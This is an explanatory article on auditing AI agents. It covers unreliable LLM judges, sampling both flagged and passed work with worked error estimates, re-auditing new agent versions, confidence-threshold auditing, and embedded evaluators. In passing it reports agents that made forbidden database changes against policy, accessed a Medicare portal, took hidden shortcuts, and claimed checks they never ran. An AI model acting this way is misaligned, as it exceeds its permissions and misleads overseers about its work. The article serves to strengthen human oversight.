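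### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Companies sometimes check an LLM judge by running it twice on the same work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that getting the same verdict twice is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Agents handled 2,160 simulated requests from customers of an airline and a retailer, and the benchmark scored them by comparing the final database with the correct one. An LLM judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%.

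In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it to. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it. Two people who labelled 120 of the conversations confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what material it had. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

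A simple rule that flagged any database change when none should have happened caught all 11. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change should happen, so a company could use it only for requests where its own software can determine that.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer does not reliably correct its errors either, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. If a judge is right only 40% of the time on some kind of task, the majority of three independent answers will be right 35% of the time.

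### Checking both piles

Experts can correct for a judge's mistakes by checking random samples of both the work it flagged and the work it passed. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and the judge flags 800 of them as wrong. Experts check 200 of the flagged tasks and find 120 errors. They also check 400 of the 9,200 unflagged tasks and find 12. Each sample represents its whole pile:

estimated errors = 800 × 120/200 + 9,200 × 12/400 = 480 + 276 = 756

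The estimated error rate is 7.6%. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is for each pile

standard error = tasks in the pile × √(share wrong × share right / tasks checked)

| Pile | Tasks | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 120 | 480 | 28 |
| Unflagged | 9,200 | 400 | 12 | 276 | 78 |
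| Both | 10,000 | 600 | 132 | 756 | 83 |

The combined standard error is the square root of 28² + 78². Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from about 593 to 919 errors, or 5.9% to 9.2%.

Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged tasks, where each error the experts find represents 23 in the total. Checking the other 600 flagged tasks would barely narrow the interval, to between 6.0% and 9.1%. Checking 600 more unflagged tasks instead would narrow it to between 6.4% and 8.7%. A company that reviews only the tasks its judge flags is therefore checking the group that contributes less to its uncertainty.

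The judge saved the experts work, since a random sample from all 10,000 tasks would need about 1,000 checks to be as precise.

The calculation assumes the experts are right. If they wrongly failed 1% of the correct work, about four of the 12 errors in the unflagged sample would be false alarms, which would add about 90 errors to the total.

The interval is also valid only for a single look at the data. Ameur and colleagues simulated auditors who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true rate after every task in only 53.5% of the simulations. An auditor who stops as soon as the result looks good can therefore easily be misled. The researchers describe a wider interval that stays valid however often auditors look, provided the agent does not change.

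### Why each new version needs its own audit

Suppose the company upgrades the agent. On the next 10,000 tasks the judge flags only 400, half the previous number. Experts check both groups again and find that 60% of the flagged tasks are wrong, as before, but so are 5% of the unflagged ones. That makes 240 + 480 = 720 errors, or 7.2%. The agent has hardly improved, but its errors have become harder for the judge to spot.

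A company that wanted to avoid a second round of checks could apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the first audit (63.5% and 96.5%). It would get an error rate of 0.9%. Ameur and colleagues give a formula for how far off such a correction will be:

error in the corrected rate = [true rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

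Here sensitivity has fallen to 33.3% and specificity has risen to 98.3%, so the formula gives −6.3 percentage points, which is 0.9% minus 7.2%.

LLM judges' error rates vary with the agent they assess. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three LLM judges assess fixes by 35 coding agents for 250 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's automated tests as the reference standard. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 40% of the typical agent's failed fixes, but the rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more like correct work.

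The benchmark's tests are known to reject some correct fixes, so the judges may sometimes have been right. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 175 fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and it agreed with the judges on 41 of them. It agreed with them no more often for strong agents than for weak ones, so faulty tests probably do not explain the pattern. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no independent engineers have reviewed the fixes.

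Li also compared 20 pairs of agent versions, mostly successive releases. The judges misjudged the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with error rates from the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the result worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The correction is unstable because the judges were poor at telling good fixes from bad.

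When GPT-6 Sol judged two customer-service agents on conversations with a retailer's customers, it scored GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o did 9 points worse by the benchmark's scoring. Claude had often broken the retailer's rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the benchmark's scoring didn't count. The judge's preference was therefore defensible, but a manager who relied on it to find which agent solved more customers' problems would have picked the wrong one.

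Judges can also miss more successes when tasks are longer. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18 to 48% in the longest third. Such misses would make agents that take more steps seem to fail more often than they do. The researchers did not rerun that analysis, and most of their own results come from simulations. In one simulation, correcting four agents' scores with the same pair of error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while random human checks kept the average error in each agent's score below 0.3 points.

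### Auditing by stated confidence

Experts could also concentrate on the work an agent is least sure about. Doctors' certainty was usually a poor guide to what autopsies would find, and an agent's may be no better. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accounts for this possibility. An expert checks every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the others. The method then adjusts the threshold according to the errors the expert finds.

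The user chooses what share of the agent's errors may go unchecked. Suppose this target is 10%, the expert spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions, and the step size, which controls how fast the threshold moves, is 0.01. An agent error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, because it suggests that many confident decisions are wrong. An error found among the doubtful decisions lowers it by 0.001. If the agent is often wrong when confident, the threshold rises until the expert is checking nearly every decision.

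Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors left unchecked stays close to the target, however unreliable the confidence scores are:

distance from target ≤ (1 / step size + 1 / spot-check rate) / expected number of errors

With these settings, the share of errors that go unchecked can differ from the 10% target by at most 120 divided by the number of errors. That limit is one percentage point after 12,000 errors but 16 points after 756, so up to 26% of errors could go unchecked and the guarantee would still hold. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare, and they propose a different measure for that case. The guarantee describes an average over many possible runs and assumes that the expert always recognises an error.

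If 10% of an agent's errors go unchecked, the share of accepted work that is wrong depends on how many errors the agent made. About 76 errors would get past the expert if the agent made 756, and 300 would if it made 3,000. The audit records can also be used to estimate the total. If the expert finds 900 errors among the doubtful decisions and 5 in spot checks of the confident ones, and each of those 5 represents 20, the estimated total is 1,000 errors, about 95 of them unchecked. But because the spot checks found only 5, the number of errors among the confident decisions could be anywhere from about 30 to 230.

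### What other methods can add

Companies could have a second model review the same work, much as hospitals have two radiologists read the same mammogram. In the note-taking audit, adding GPT-5.5 and a tie-breaker to Opus 5 raised the share of claims upheld by only one percentage point. Models may also make the same mistakes, especially if they share an underlying model. Majority votes by Li's three judges misjudged the difference between coding agents by 4.3 points on average, slightly more than single judges did. With the customer-service agents, combining four judges worked better because some erred in opposite directions. Without human checks, a company cannot know whether its models make the same mistakes or offsetting ones. If they share blind spots, an estimate of missed errors based on their agreement would be too low.

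Later events can reveal mistakes that every reviewer missed. Software teams can count how often engineers undo an agent's changes, much as medical researchers count strokes that follow a visit for dizziness. Suppose engineers undo 30 of 1,000 changes by an agent within a month and 18 of 1,000 similar changes by colleagues. The excess of 12 per 1,000 suggests that the agent does worse than its colleagues, but it isn't the agent's error rate, because some of the colleagues' changes were wrong too. Managers may also give agents the easier jobs, which would make the excess smaller. Engineers sometimes undo a sound change because plans have changed, or keep a faulty one because nobody has noticed the fault.

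Some events are discovered long after they happen. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, but the company did not learn of it until August, so a count of June's incidents made at the end of July would have missed it. The manager who received the wrong invoice total may never find out, because later events may not contradict the figure.

Agents' own reports are weak evidence, because agents sometimes report checks they did not do. However, such claims did not seem to mislead Li's judges. Showing them the agent's closing message along with a failed fix changed their acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which could easily be chance. This doesn't rule out an effect on people, who may read only the message. Automatic logs are more useful than an agent's account, because they can show whether it opened a file or changed a database. But a log of the invoice task would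 show that the agent had opened all 60 invoices, and a reviewer would still have to notice that one was in Canadian dollars.

Experts who know the problem well provide the best reference standard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents had tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. These reviewers had worked on the same questions, and the agents could not look up the answers because none had been published. However, the reviewers may have preferred their own approach, and two rejections out of two are compatible with a true rejection rate as low as about 22%.

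Even experts can miss mistakes if they see only the finished work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory where agents seemed to have completed a task until closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. They argue that reviewers need to see an agent's steps as well as its result, and warn that people can become complacent when an agent is usually right. In the audit of 10,000 tasks, experts would read about 32 sound results in the unflagged pile for every wrong one. Planting a few errors in the pile would show whether they were still paying attention.

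### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies that build AI agents have far more information about how the agents fail than clients do, since clients can check only the work they receive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September both companies and four others signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit.

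Embedded evaluators could read logs and internal incident reports, and test new versions before release. To estimate an error rate, they would also need, like inspectors of company audits, to review some cases chosen at random and occasionally re-read old ones in case their own standards had changed.

The pledges were a response to fears about the most advanced models, so the evaluators may spend little time on ordinary mistakes such as a wrong currency. Clients' files are also often confidential, so evaluators inside an AI company could check the manager's report only if she let them see her invoices. She could, however, have an accountant check a random sample of her agent's reports without asking anyone.
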